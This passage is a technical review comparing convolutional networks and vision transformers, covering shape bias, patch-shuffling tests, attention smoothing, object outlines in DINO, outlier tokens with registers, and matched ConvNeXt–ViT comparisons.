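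Other factors changed along with the kernels. RepLKNet-31B trained for 300 epochs, but the only RepLKNet-3 that Ding and colleagues describe trained for 120, with weaker regularization. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, tripling the number of epochs raised shape bias by 7.0 points. RepLKNet-31B also uses about 19% more computation than RepLKNet-3. It differs from Swin-B in using batch normalization instead of layer normalization, overlapping convolutions instead of patches at the input, and a 5 × 5 kernel alongside each large one during training.

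Ding and colleagues published the shape-bias scores only as a graph, so it is hard to judge whether training length could explain much of the difference. But they also trained versions with 3 × 3, 7 × 7, 13 × 13 and 31 × 31 kernels for the same 120 epochs, and measuring shape bias and receptive field in all of them would be a much cleaner test of kernel size.

Hermann and colleagues' results give mixed support to the receptive-field account. BagNet-17, a CNN that classifies from separate patches of 17 × 17 pixels, learned to recognize texture more accurately than shape when they trained it on each task. A network with such a narrow view does seem to have trouble with shape, but beyond that point a wider view isn't always what matters. ResNet-50 went from 19.5% to 62.2% shape bias without larger kernels, and its version with 7 × 7 attention windows did no better than the convolutional one.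 Training could have enlarged the convolutional ResNet-50's effective receptive field, but nobody measured it.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

A network can favor texture when texture and shape conflict, yet not need texture to recognize an object. For example, a network might be able to recognize a cat from either its outline or its fur. If it always chose texture in a conflict, answering "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin, its shape bias would be zero. It would still recognize an ordinary cat with its fur smoothed away.

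Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test conflates the two. They also object that its texture cue includes color and fragments of shape, and that there is more texture to detect because it covers the background as well as the object. In the original human experiment, people answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories, which could have biased them towards shape.

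They instead weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy a network keeps. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffle the patches. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of parts. To weaken texture, they apply a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remains, for 800 images in 16 categories.

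| | Parameters (millions) | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 26 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 26 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| DeiT-B | 87 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 |

The modern recipe, from Wightman and colleagues, trains for 600 epochs, while the basic recipe trains for 100 epochs with only random crops and flips. Under the 6 × 6 shuffle, ViT-B/16 leads the ResNet-50 trained with the basic recipe by 36.0 points. Switching the ResNet-50 to the modern recipe removes 34.2 points of that lead and about three quarters of DeiT-B's lead.

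DeiT-B and Swin-B remain roughly 10 points ahead of the modern ResNet-50, but they have more than three times as many parameters, so size might explain some or all of the gap. DeiT-S and Swin-T would be fairer comparisons, but Burgert and colleagues did not test them. They also did not test a transformer trained with the basic recipe, so one of the four combinations of architecture and recipe is missing, as it is in the experiments by Bai and colleagues.

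Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, because the basic ResNet-50 loses far more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing. But the shuffling removes more shape than the smoothing removes texture. By their measures on ImageNet images, the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, while a smoothing filter almost identical to the one they used left 52% of the texture. A network that used both cues equally might well lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Comparing different networks under the same treatment avoids this problem, so the evidence about training recipes is stronger than the evidence about which cue matters most.

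Shuffling also creates artificial edges where patches meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only these edges from a shuffled image onto the intact one.

| Accuracy (%) | 4 × 4, borders only | 4 × 4, shuffled | 8 × 8, borders only | 8 × 8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 80.9 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 87.0 | 83.7 | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

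On the 4 × 4 grid, the modern ResNet-50 does almost as badly with borders alone as with shuffled patches, so its drop in performance may have more to do with the borders than with shape. On the 8 × 8 grid, the borders disrupt both ResNets but hardly affect ConvNeXt V2, although the modern ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt V2 handle the shuffle equally well. The test therefore measures tolerance of borders as well as use of shape, and networks differ in both.

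CutMix creates similar edges during training, which can teach a network to tolerate them. Burgert and colleagues compiled their networks' training settings from papers, code and model pages. In their list, every network that kept at least 60% of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle was trained with CutMix. Of the five that fell below 45%, only ConvMixer was. They acknowledge that augmentations resembling the test could influence the results. Training one network with and without CutMix would show how much of the improvement is specific to pasted edges.

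### Pretraining data

Pretraining on more images could change which cues a network uses, but published comparisons rarely vary the data alone. Ding and colleagues tested RepLKNet-31B and Swin-B both after training on ImageNet-1K and after pretraining on ImageNet-22K. With ImageNet-22K pretraining, the two networks again tied on accuracy, at 85.2% on 224-pixel images. Of the differences in shape bias, Ding and colleagues attribute only the ImageNet-1K Swin's low score to its local windows. Both Swins use windowed attention, so the windows alone cannot explain any difference between them.

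That difference can't be attributed to the number of images either. RepLKNet-31B was pretrained on ImageNet-22K for 90 epochs, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K for 30 epochs without CutMix or Mixup. The version trained only on ImageNet-1K used both augmentations throughout its 300 epochs. The two versions therefore differ in the number of images, the length of training and the augmentation at the end, any of which could affect shape bias.

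The results of Burgert and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset is not enough by itself. These networks from their comparison have the most informative differences in training data.

| Network | Training data | Accuracy kept, 6 × 6 shuffle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | ImageNet-1K | 73.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-22K, then ImageNet-1K | 63.6 |
| EfficientNet-B5, a CNN | JFT-300M, then ImageNet-1K | 24.0 |
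| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 400 million images with captions | 75.8 |

DeiT-B does better than ViT-B/16, although it has the same number of parameters and was trained on fewer images. EfficientNet-B5 had access to about 300 million images but did worse than a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K with the basic recipe. CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, comes closest to people. It has the largest dataset in the table, but it also has a different training objective. Because recipes also vary between the networks, these figures show only that the number of images is a poor predictor of how well a network copes with disrupted shape.

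The content of the training images also matters. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on photographs, medical images and satellite images, using only random crops and flips as augmentation. The networks trained on photographs lost the most accuracy when patches were shuffled, while those trained on satellite images depended more on texture and those trained on medical images more on color. The categories and some training settings also differed between datasets, but the architecture was the same. Evidently, a CNN learns to use the cues that help with its task rather than having one fixed preference.

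### Textures in VGG-19 and three transformers

*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, July 2026) again points to architecture as the explanation. The study compared the layers of one CNN, VGG-19, with those of CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, a transformer that generates images piece by piece. It used natural textures and three kinds of synthetic copies, from simple black-and-white patterns to realistic color images. It compared the layers using information imbalance, the nearest-neighbour measure that Mahaut and Baroni used for ConvNeXt and ViT.

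The three transformers represented all kinds of texture similarly. VGG-19's representations matched theirs only weakly on synthetic textures, more closely on natural ones, and most closely on photographs of objects. De Paolis and colleagues suggest that architecture may be the main reason, since the transformers all use attention but were trained with different objectives.

That argument has some force, because if three different objectives lead to similar representations, the objective can't matter very much. But VGG-19 is the only network trained to predict class labels, and it is an older design without skip connections. iGPT also has almost ten times as many parameters as VGG-19. Because the study includes only one CNN, any of these differences could produce the same result as a difference between convolution and attention.

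The networks' training data differed too. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, according to Burgert and colleagues, although de Paolis and colleagues write that all four networks were trained on ImageNet. At least the comparison between VGG-19 and CLIP therefore changes data, objective and architecture together.

Another possible cause is how the study summarized each layer. De Paolis and colleagues averaged each transformer's tokens over all positions but describe no such averaging for VGG-19. This difference could matter a great deal for synthetic textures, which reproduce the original's patterns in different places. If VGG-19's features kept their positions, a texture and its copy would score as dissimilar even if they contained the same patterns.

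The way the most realistic copies were made suggests that this did happen. An algorithm adjusted each copy until its Gram matrices matched those of the original in five layers of VGG-19 itself. Unlike the Gram matrices in CKA, which compare images, these compare channels within one image:

G(i, j) = Σ F(i, p) · F(j, p), summed over all positions p

Here F(i, p) is the activation of channel i at position p. Because the sum runs over positions, moving a pattern elsewhere leaves G almost unchanged. In VGG-19, each original and its copy have nearly the same G. Yet de Paolis and colleagues found almost no relation between VGG-19's representations of the two sets, with a score of about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means that all nearest neighbours match. CLIP scored at least 0.9. VGG-19 therefore contains the information that links a texture to its copy, but the nearest-neighbour comparison didn't detect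 it.

The comparison with people has the same weakness, because it relies on the same scores. In the experiment, 51 participants saw three textures for a fifth of a second and picked the odd one out. The transformers' scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.94 to 0.96, and VGG-19's at 0.66. Each correlation is calculated from only six pairs of texture types, too few to show reliably that VGG-19 matches people less closely.

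de Paolis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one CNN, though they expect others to behave like it. The ConvNeXt trained with the DINOv3 method, which Mahaut and Baroni included in their study, would be a more informative choice than another label-trained CNN. Comparing it with a ViT trained by the same method, with both networks' features averaged over positions, would remove most of the differences that now accompany convolution.

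## Smoothing, object outlines and outlier tokens in attention models

A better recipe or larger patches can remove much of the gap in robustness and shape bias, but some other differences seem more closely tied to attention. Attention layers smooth their input, the attention maps of some ViTs show object outlines, and many ViTs produce a few outlier background tokens with abnormally large values. Smoothing follows partly from the attention formula, although trained weights can counteract it. Outlines and outliers depend at least as much on the training objective and the readout as on attention.

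### Why attention tends to smooth

Because attention weights are positive and sum to one, each channel of the output lies between the smallest and largest values of that channel in the value vectors. A convolution can go outside that range because its weights may be negative.

Suppose one channel alternates between 5 and 3 along a row of tokens. Its mean of 4 is the component with the lowest spatial frequency, and its alternation of ±1 around that mean has the highest frequency possible in a row of tokens. The table shows the result when each output mixes a token with its two neighbours.

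| | Weights (left, centre, right) | Values | Mean | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | 5, 3, 5, 3 | 4 | ±1 |
| Attention | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 4.2, 3.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 4 | ±0.2 |
| Convolution | −0.5, 2, −0.5 | 7, 1, 7, 1 | 4 | ±3 |

A convolution could also learn the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which would blur the row just as much, but attention can't learn the weights in the last row.

*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that every softmax attention matrix is a low-pass filter, whatever the queries and keys. In the paper's definition, this means that applying the same matrix repeatedly leaves only the constant part of the signal, which all tokens share. *Centered Self-Attention Layers* (2023) traces this to the matrix's eigenvalues. The largest is 1 and the others are all smaller in size, so repeated multiplication shrinks everything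 except the shared part. The paper proposes making the weights sum to zero instead of one.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a single layer smooths its input. Suppose eight tokens have the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. If odd-numbered tokens attend almost entirely to the first token and even-numbered tokens to the fifth, the output is about 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the fastest possible alternation. Applying the same weights again gives nearly all zeros, as the theorem requires, but a real transformer computes new weights in every layer.

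Whether a block smooths its input also depends on its skip connection and value weight v, because the output is the input plus v times the attention average. In the first example, v = 0.5 gives a mean of 6 and an alternation of ±1.1, so the alternation falls from 25% of the mean to 18%. With v = −0.5, the same attention weights sharpen the signal, because the mean is 2 and the alternation is ±0.9, or 45% of the mean.

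Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, show that smoothing depends on the eigenvalues of the value and projection weights. They find that it isn't inevitable, even in existing pretrained transformers. Training sets those weights, so how much a network smooths depends on training as well as the attention formula.

### Frequencies in trained networks

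Park and Kim measured smoothing in trained networks by taking the Fourier transform of each layer's feature map and subtracting the log amplitude of the lowest frequency from that of the highest. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, the attention layers almost always lowered this difference and the MLPs raised it, except in the early layers, where attention raised it too. ResNet tended to amplify high frequencies. Attention in PiT and Swin mostly behaved as it did in the ViT.

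The ResNet and the ViT were trained with the same DeiT-style recipe, so the recipe doesn't explain the difference between them. The comparison between attention and MLP layers is even better controlled, because both are in the same trained network.

That second contrast also weakens the claim about convolution, because an MLP has no spatial filter and still raises high frequencies. Activation functions or channel mixing could cause this, and ResNet has both. The measurements are therefore better evidence that attention smooths than that spatial convolution sharpens.

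Park and Kim also added random noise of different frequencies to the test images. High-frequency noise harmed the ResNet more than the ViT, while low-frequency noise harmed the ViT more. They connect this with texture bias in CNNs and shape bias in ViTs. The connection is plausible but can't fully explain these biases, since Hermann and colleagues made a ResNet-50 prefer shape through augmentation and longer training alone. Park and Kim used only one style of training recipe, so their results don't show how much training changes the smoothing itself.

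### Smoothing without attention

Operations other than attention can also smooth feature maps. Park and Kim point out that even a fixed 2 × 2 blur gives a CNN some of the benefits they attribute to attention, and that other researchers have replaced a transformer's attention with average pooling.

Large convolution kernels may smooth as well. In *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception*, Yun, Yoo and colleagues (2025) ran 240 simulations on a 16 × 16 grid of patches. Small kernels passed both low and somewhat higher frequencies, while larger ones behaved increasingly like low-pass filters, as attention did. But the weights were random, and a trained kernel can have any pattern of positive and negative weights. Yun and colleagues also defined frequency from the graph of positions that each operation connects, so their scale differs from Park and Kim's.

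*Partial Large Kernel CNNs for Efficient Super-Resolution* (2024) reports that in a CNN trained to increase image resolution, large kernels favoured low frequencies and small kernels favoured high ones. The attention layers of a comparable transformer also favoured low frequencies. This suggests that a convolution with a large enough kernel can learn to smooth, at least for that task. Park and Kim's layer-by-layer measurement would test the same idea in image classifiers such as ConvNeXt and RepLKNet, but nobody seems to have published it for either model.

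Attention is thus not necessary for smoothing. It isn't strictly sufficient either, given the early layers of the ViT and the role of the value weights. But its positive weights promote smoothing under any training recipe, so smoothing is more credible as an effect of attention than object outlines or outlier tokens are.

### Object outlines in DINO

In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced DINO, a way of training without labels. A student network learns to match a teacher network's output on different crops of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. They found that the resulting ViTs contain explicit information about which pixels belong to which object. This information appeared less clearly in supervised ViTs and in CNNs.

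The outlines appear in the last layer's attention from the class token. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) gives the usual procedure, which scores each patch p by

score(p) = q(CLS) · k(p)

It then averages the scores over heads and applies a threshold to get a mask. This method doesn't work on an ordinary CNN, which has no class token, queries or keys. Any comparison with a CNN therefore requires a different method, and the result may depend on which one is used.

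Among ViTs, the training objective affects how well attention outlines objects. *Teaching Matters* measured how well attention masks overlapped with annotated objects. MoCo, MAE and BEiT, all trained without labels, could match DINO. ViTs trained with class labels or captions did much worse in their late layers, but were more comparable in their early and middle layers. Supervised ViTs therefore separate objects from background, but their final attention maps show this less clearly. In the final layer of the caption-trained CLIP, overlap improved greatly when the masks came from the patch tokens' attention instead of the class token's.

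*ViTAMINS* (2026) also found that attention maps separated foreground from background under every self-supervised method whose maps it showed. On a video segmentation test, its own runs of three earlier methods, including DINO, scored between 39.1 and 42.2 with a small ViT, while it lists a score of 61.8 for the original small DINO ViT. Training details or the test set-up evidently affect the score more than the choice between these methods.

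Object outlines can also appear in models trained only with labels. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) compared ordinary ViTs with CRATE, a transformer designed to be easier to interpret mathematically. When trained with labels, the small ViT scored 14.1 on segmentation and the small CRATE scored 23.9. The small ViT scored 27.0 when trained with DINO, a self-supervised method. Changing the design therefore closed about three quarters of the gap that had seemed to come from self-supervision.

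### Reading CNNs and ViTs the same way

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) introduces a measure that works for both ViTs and CNNs. It computes the cosine similarity between the features at each position and a vector for the whole image, which is the class token for ViTs and the average over positions for CNNs. The table gives the percentage of images in which the most similar position fell inside the box around the object.

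| Training | ResNet | ViT | ResNet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 25.7 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | 25.8 |
| Captions | 53.9 | 39.8 | 14.1 |

On this measure, the CNNs locate objects better than the ViTs. The DINO ViT, known for attention maps that outline objects, scores only 2.6 points higher than the ViT trained on class labels. DINO training raises the ResNet's score by 2.7 points, so its benefit does not appear to be limited to networks with attention.

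Placing a point inside an object's box is much less than tracing its outline, and a random point would often land in the box too, because ImageNet's objects tend to be large. The readouts also differ, since the ResNet's image vector is the average of the positions it is compared with. But averaging alone doesn't seem to be the explanation, because in a separate test of object location with a label-trained ViT-B/32, mean pooling scored 15.3% and an attention-based readout scored 14.1%.

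Choosing which patches to average made a far larger difference. For each channel, Shi and colleagues' readout averages only the patches whose features change least under a smoothing filter across channels, and they train the network with this readout. Averaging seven patches per channel raised the ViT-B/32's location score to 32.1%. In a small ViT trained with labels, the readout raised a segmentation score from 29.5 to 41.9, closing 68% of the gap to a DINO ViT with its usual readout (47.7).

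Attention contributes to the ViTs' poor scores in the table above. Shi and colleagues replaced global attention in a ViT-S with attention in small windows and retrained it. With windows in every layer, the most similar patch fell inside the box for 59.8% of images instead of 50.1%. The windowed network still computes its mixing weights from the image, so this is direct evidence about the effect of attention's reach. But accuracy also fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the networks differed in more than where they locate objects.

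They also trained a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 with identical hyperparameters, and the ViT scored lower throughout training. But the ViT apparently reached only about 62% accuracy, far below what it reaches with a good recipe. The comparison doesn't show what happens under a recipe that suits a ViT.

Object outlines in an attention map require attention, but a network can encode where an object is without it. Attention also doesn't guarantee clear outlines, because they depend on the training objective, the readout and the layer.

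### DINOv3's ConvNeXt models

*DINOv3* (2025), a later and much larger version of the method, includes a family of ConvNeXts. According to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026), these networks have 29 to 198 million parameters and learn to reproduce the features of a ViT with 7 billion parameters. The ViT was trained without labels on about 1.7 billion images.

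*DINOv3* reports strong results for the family on tasks that need a prediction at every position, such as segmentation. It concludes that large models can be distilled into smaller ones with little or no loss of quality. If that holds for the ConvNeXts too, a CNN can represent much of the spatial information that a self-supervised ViT has learned, without using attention.

Distillation trains the students to match the features of a teacher that uses attention, so it doesn't show that a CNN would have found those features by itself. The DINO-trained ResNet in Shi and colleagues' comparison is a more direct test of what a CNN learns from this kind of objective, though ResNet is an older design. A ConvNeXt trained with DINOv3's own objective and data, without a ViT teacher, would show how much the teacher's attention matters.

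### Outlier tokens and registers

DINO's successor, DINOv2, was trained on 142 million images. It did well on most tasks but poorly with LOST, an algorithm that locates objects from a network's features, so more training data did not simply make DINO's object outlines clearer. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the poor LOST results to a few tokens with abnormally large norms (vector lengths).

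In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms below 100. Darcet and colleagues counted a token as an outlier if its norm exceeded 150, a cutoff they chose by eye to separate the two peaks in the distribution. Outliers made up 2.37% of tokens, or about six of the 256 in a 224-pixel image. They became distinct around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes had them.

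Outliers mostly occurred in uniform background areas, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what the outliers contained. The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent.

| Task | Ordinary token | Outlier | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token's own position | 41.7 | 22.8 | |
| ImageNet classes | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
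| Aircraft models | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

Outlier tokens carry less information about their own patch than other tokens do, and often far more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network reuses redundant patches to store global information. They added registers, which are extra learned tokens that take part in attention but are not used in the output. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, and they used four in most experiments. With registers, DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and LOST's success rate with DINOv2 on one dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. For OpenCLIP, registers removed the outliers but slightly lowered LOST's success rate, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

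### Which networks have outliers

Size and long training don't fully account for the outliers. Darcet and colleagues found them in base-sized ViTs trained with labels (DeiT-III) and captions (OpenCLIP). *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports them in even smaller models, and OpenCLIP's base model was affected at least as much as its huge one.

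*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found a closely related sign, individual activation values far larger than the rest, in large ViTs trained with CLIP and DINOv2 but not in one trained with MAE. *Mamba-R* (2024) reports similar artifacts in Vision Mamba, which passes information along the sequence of patches with a recurrent layer instead of attention. Shi and colleagues checked three ResNets.

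| Network | Self-attention | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | Yes | Yes |
| DINOv2, small and base | Yes | No |
| DINO ViT | Yes | No |
| MAE, large | Yes | No |
| DeiT-III, small | Yes | Yes |
| OpenCLIP, base | Yes | Yes |
| PVT-b2, a hierarchical transformer | Yes | Yes |
| Vision Mamba | No | Yes |
| ResNets trained with labels, DINO or captions | No | No |

Attention is not sufficient to produce outlier tokens, because ViTs trained with DINO or MAE lack them. If Vision Mamba's artifacts are the same phenomenon, attention isn't necessary either. The ResNets are the only CNNs in the table, and they differ from ViTs in many ways besides convolution. Their hierarchical design probably isn't enough to prevent outliers, since PVT-b2 also lowers its resolution in stages. An isotropic ConvNeXt trained with DeiT-III's recipe would be a better test of convolution's effect.

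The outliers may not even have the same function in every transformer. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the classification probe on PVT-b2 and Swin-S. Outliers did worse than ordinary tokens in PVT-b2 (63.5% against 69.3%) and only 2 points better in Swin-S. These figures need some care because the cutoff was the top 2% of norms in each model, which labels some tokens as outliers even in a network with no unusually high norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that a token with an ordinary norm can attract a lot of attention, so artifacts in attention maps and high-norm tokens aren't always the same thing.

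### What causes the outliers

One explanation for outlier tokens is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when no patch is useful. An uninformative background token can then receive the excess attention and become an "attention sink". *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reviews changes to attention that prevent outliers from forming, either by letting its output be exactly zero or by adding a gate that can shut it off. It also notes that registers only move the sink from background patches to the added tokens. The constraint that makes attention average its inputs may therefore also encourage outliers.

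*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that a small set of "register neurons" in the MLP layers writes the large values into the outlier tokens. Redirecting these neurons' activity to an extra, untrained token at test time worked about as well as training with registers. The outliers therefore involve the MLPs as well as attention, which may help explain why a network without attention can have similar outliers.

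*Massive Activations* finds that the extreme values stay almost the same from image to image, and concludes that they act as fixed biases. Fixed values can't store information about a particular image, but they occupy only a few of a token's channels. The other channels could still hold the global information that Darcet and colleagues detected.

Shi and colleagues regard high norms as a late symptom of a broader tendency. They argue that a ViT with global attention and only one label per image can easily spread information about the object into the many background patches. Registers removed the high norms in their supervised ViT, but the share of images whose most similar patch lay on the object fell slightly, from 42.7% to 41.5%. Their selective readout raised this share to 55.1% and also removed the high norms, while keeping global attention.

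The timing suggests that the two problems are distinct. In the supervised ViT, the most similar patch tended to lie in the background from the start, while DINOv2's high norms appeared only after a third of training. Baxevanakis and colleagues still consider the cause of the outliers an open question. Softmax attention is probably one of several conditions for them in ViTs, along with the objective, the readout, the size of the network and the length of training.

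## ConvNeXt and ViT compared in matched pairs

ConvNeXt is a fairer comparison for ViTs than ResNet is, because it shares many of their design components. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared ConvNeXt-B with ViT-B/16 under two training methods. On every property in the table below, changing the training method had a larger average effect than changing the architecture. But the effect of architecture often depended on the training method, and its effect on shape bias reversed in larger networks.

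### The two pairs

The four networks have 87 to 89 million parameters and need similar amounts of computation. The supervised ConvNeXt and ViT were trained first on ImageNet-22K and then on ImageNet-1K, and both reach 85.5% accuracy. The CLIP versions were trained on LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned images. They classify images "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet labels, by choosing the class whose name has the text vector most similar to the image's vector. With this method, ConvNeXt reaches 66.3% accuracy and ViT reaches 67.0%.

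The networks in each pair share a dataset and have nearly equal accuracy, but their training recipes may differ. The supervised ViT is a DeiT-III, trained with a recipe improved specifically for ViTs, while ConvNeXt comes from Liu and colleagues. Vishniakov and colleagues state that they could not control the number or quality of the samples each network saw, because they used pretrained models. Networks trained on the same dataset can go through it a different number of times.

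Switching from supervised training to CLIP changes the objective, the images, and how the network assigns a class, so the comparison can show that training matters but not which part of it matters.

### The size of each change

Most of the measures need a short definition. ImageNet-X labels ImageNet's test images with 16 factors, such as pose, texture or a blocked view, that can make an object harder to recognize. For each factor,

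error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

Calibration error measures how far a network's confidence is from its accuracy. Predictions go into 15 bins by confidence, and the gaps are averaged:

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in bin m) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

If half the predictions have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% for both, the calibration error is 5%.

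The two invariance rows give the percentage of its ordinary accuracy that a network keeps when the image is enlarged threefold or the crop moves by 100 pixels. Transfer is the average accuracy of linear probes on 19 other datasets. The synthetic images are photorealistic computer renderings of ImageNet classes. The last two columns give the average size of each change, whether up or down, calculated from the published scores.

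| | ConvNeXt, supervised | ViT, supervised | ConvNeXt, CLIP | ViT, CLIP | Change of architecture | Change of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error ratio | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Shape bias (%) | 33.3 | 39.8 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 3.5 | 9.6 |
| Calibration error, ImageNet (%) | 2.5 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Calibration error, ImageNet-R (%) | 2.8 | 4.1 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 1.1 | 10.3 |
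| Accuracy kept, enlarged (%) | 80.1 | 64.1 | 50.2 | 53.9 | 9.8 | 20.1 |
| Accuracy kept, shifted (%) | 97.3 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Transfer accuracy (%) | 71.0 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on synthetic images (%) | 32.2 | 29.4 | 27.0 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

Training has a larger effect than architecture in every row, from less than twice as large for transfer to about ten times as large for calibration on ImageNet-R. Some of this is because the CLIP networks are about 19 points less accurate on ImageNet than the supervised ones.

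The supervised ConvNeXt got 14.5% of all images wrong, so its error ratio of 1.43 corresponds to an error of about 21% on the difficult images. The CLIP ConvNeXt had a lower ratio, 1.23, because its mistakes were spread more evenly, but it got 33.7% of all images wrong and about 41% of the difficult ones. Within each pair, the two architectures had similar ratios on most factors. The supervised pair differed only on unusual styles and on objects partly hidden by a person. All four networks had their highest ratio on objects with an unusual texture.

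CLIP training lowers accuracy on synthetic images, but the CLIP networks keep a slightly larger share of their ordinary ImageNet accuracy (41% against 38% for ConvNeXt, and 38% against 34% for ViT). ConvNeXt leads ViT on both measures. It also leads in six of the seven comparisons that Vishniakov and colleagues made across network sizes, which makes this one of the more consistent differences between the architectures.

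The transfer result is much less consistent. The supervised ConvNeXt leads the supervised ViT by 3.2 points, but the CLIP networks tie. ConvNeXt's advantage evidently depends on how the networks were trained, so the supervised pair alone is not enough to conclude that convolution learns more transferable features.

Calibration also changes with size. The base CLIP networks are badly overconfident on ImageNet, but the large ones have calibration errors of 1.7% (ConvNeXt) and 3.0% (ViT), compared with 2.9% and 4.7% for their supervised counterparts. On ImageNet-R, the large CLIP networks are still worse calibrated than the supervised ones. The large CLIP networks were trained on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, so either size or data could explain the improvement.

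### Shape bias in larger networks

The supervised ViT-B has a higher shape bias than ConvNeXt-B. Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that convolution's local filters may make ConvNeXt rely more on texture, but their results for larger networks don't fit this explanation well.

| Shape bias (%) | Supervised | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 39.8 | 56.9 |
| ViT-L | 51.3 | 53.9 |

ViT's shape bias is 11.5 points higher than ConvNeXt's with supervised training and 3.0 points lower with CLIP training, an interaction of 14.5 points. CLIP training raises ConvNeXt's shape bias by 17.1 points and ViT's by only 2.6. The accuracies within each pair differ by no more than 0.4 points, so accuracy can't explain the reversal. Size can't easily explain it either, since the ConvNeXt has 198 million parameters and the ViT has 304 million with both kinds of training. In the largest CLIP networks, ConvNeXt's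 lead grows to 8.5 points.

A convolutional network can therefore be biased toward shape, as Hermann and colleagues had already found with ResNet-50. This comparison again uses published networks, so the ConvNeXt and ViT trained on LAION-2B may have had different augmentation, which also affects shape bias.

### Enlarged and shifted images

ConvNeXt's clearest advantage is on enlarged images. Enlarging an image threefold leaves only about a ninth of the usual area in view. The supervised ConvNeXt-B classifies 68.5% of these images correctly, compared with 54.8% for ViT-B. ConvNeXt leads in six of the seven comparisons. The exception is with CLIP, where ViT-B is ahead by 2.8 points, though the large CLIP ConvNeXt leads ViT-L by 50.6% to 41.4%.

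Such a regular pattern suggests an effect of architecture. Cropping during training could also contribute, because training on small crops exposes a network to many enlarged objects. Separating the two effects would require training both networks with the same range of crops.

Shifting the image affects ConvNeXt and ViT almost equally. After a shift of 100 pixels, the supervised ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B by only 0.6 points. This is a little surprising, because convolution applies the same filters at every position in the image. Random cropping, which moves objects around during training, may teach a ViT most of the shift tolerance that convolution has built in.

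Even models with the same architecture can differ greatly in how well they tolerate higher resolution. When the input resolution rises from 224 to 512 pixels, the supervised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy falls only from 85.5% to 83.7%, but the CLIP ConvNeXt-B's falls from 66.3% to 32.2%.

### Comparisons with more control over training

Chen, Yu and colleagues (*ViTamin*, 2024) avoided the main limitation of the published CLIP networks by training their own. They trained ConvNeXt and ViT with the same CLIP recipe and counted the samples each processed from DataComp-1B, a dataset of about 1.28 billion captioned images.

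ViT-B/16's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 45.8% after 128 million samples, 60.0% after 512 million and 65.6% after 1.28 billion. At 1.28 billion, ConvNeXt-B was 0.3 points behind. The ViT's 5.6-point gain between 512 million and 1.28 billion samples was almost twenty times that gap. Training two models on different numbers of samples could therefore easily affect their accuracy more than architecture does, at least this early in training.

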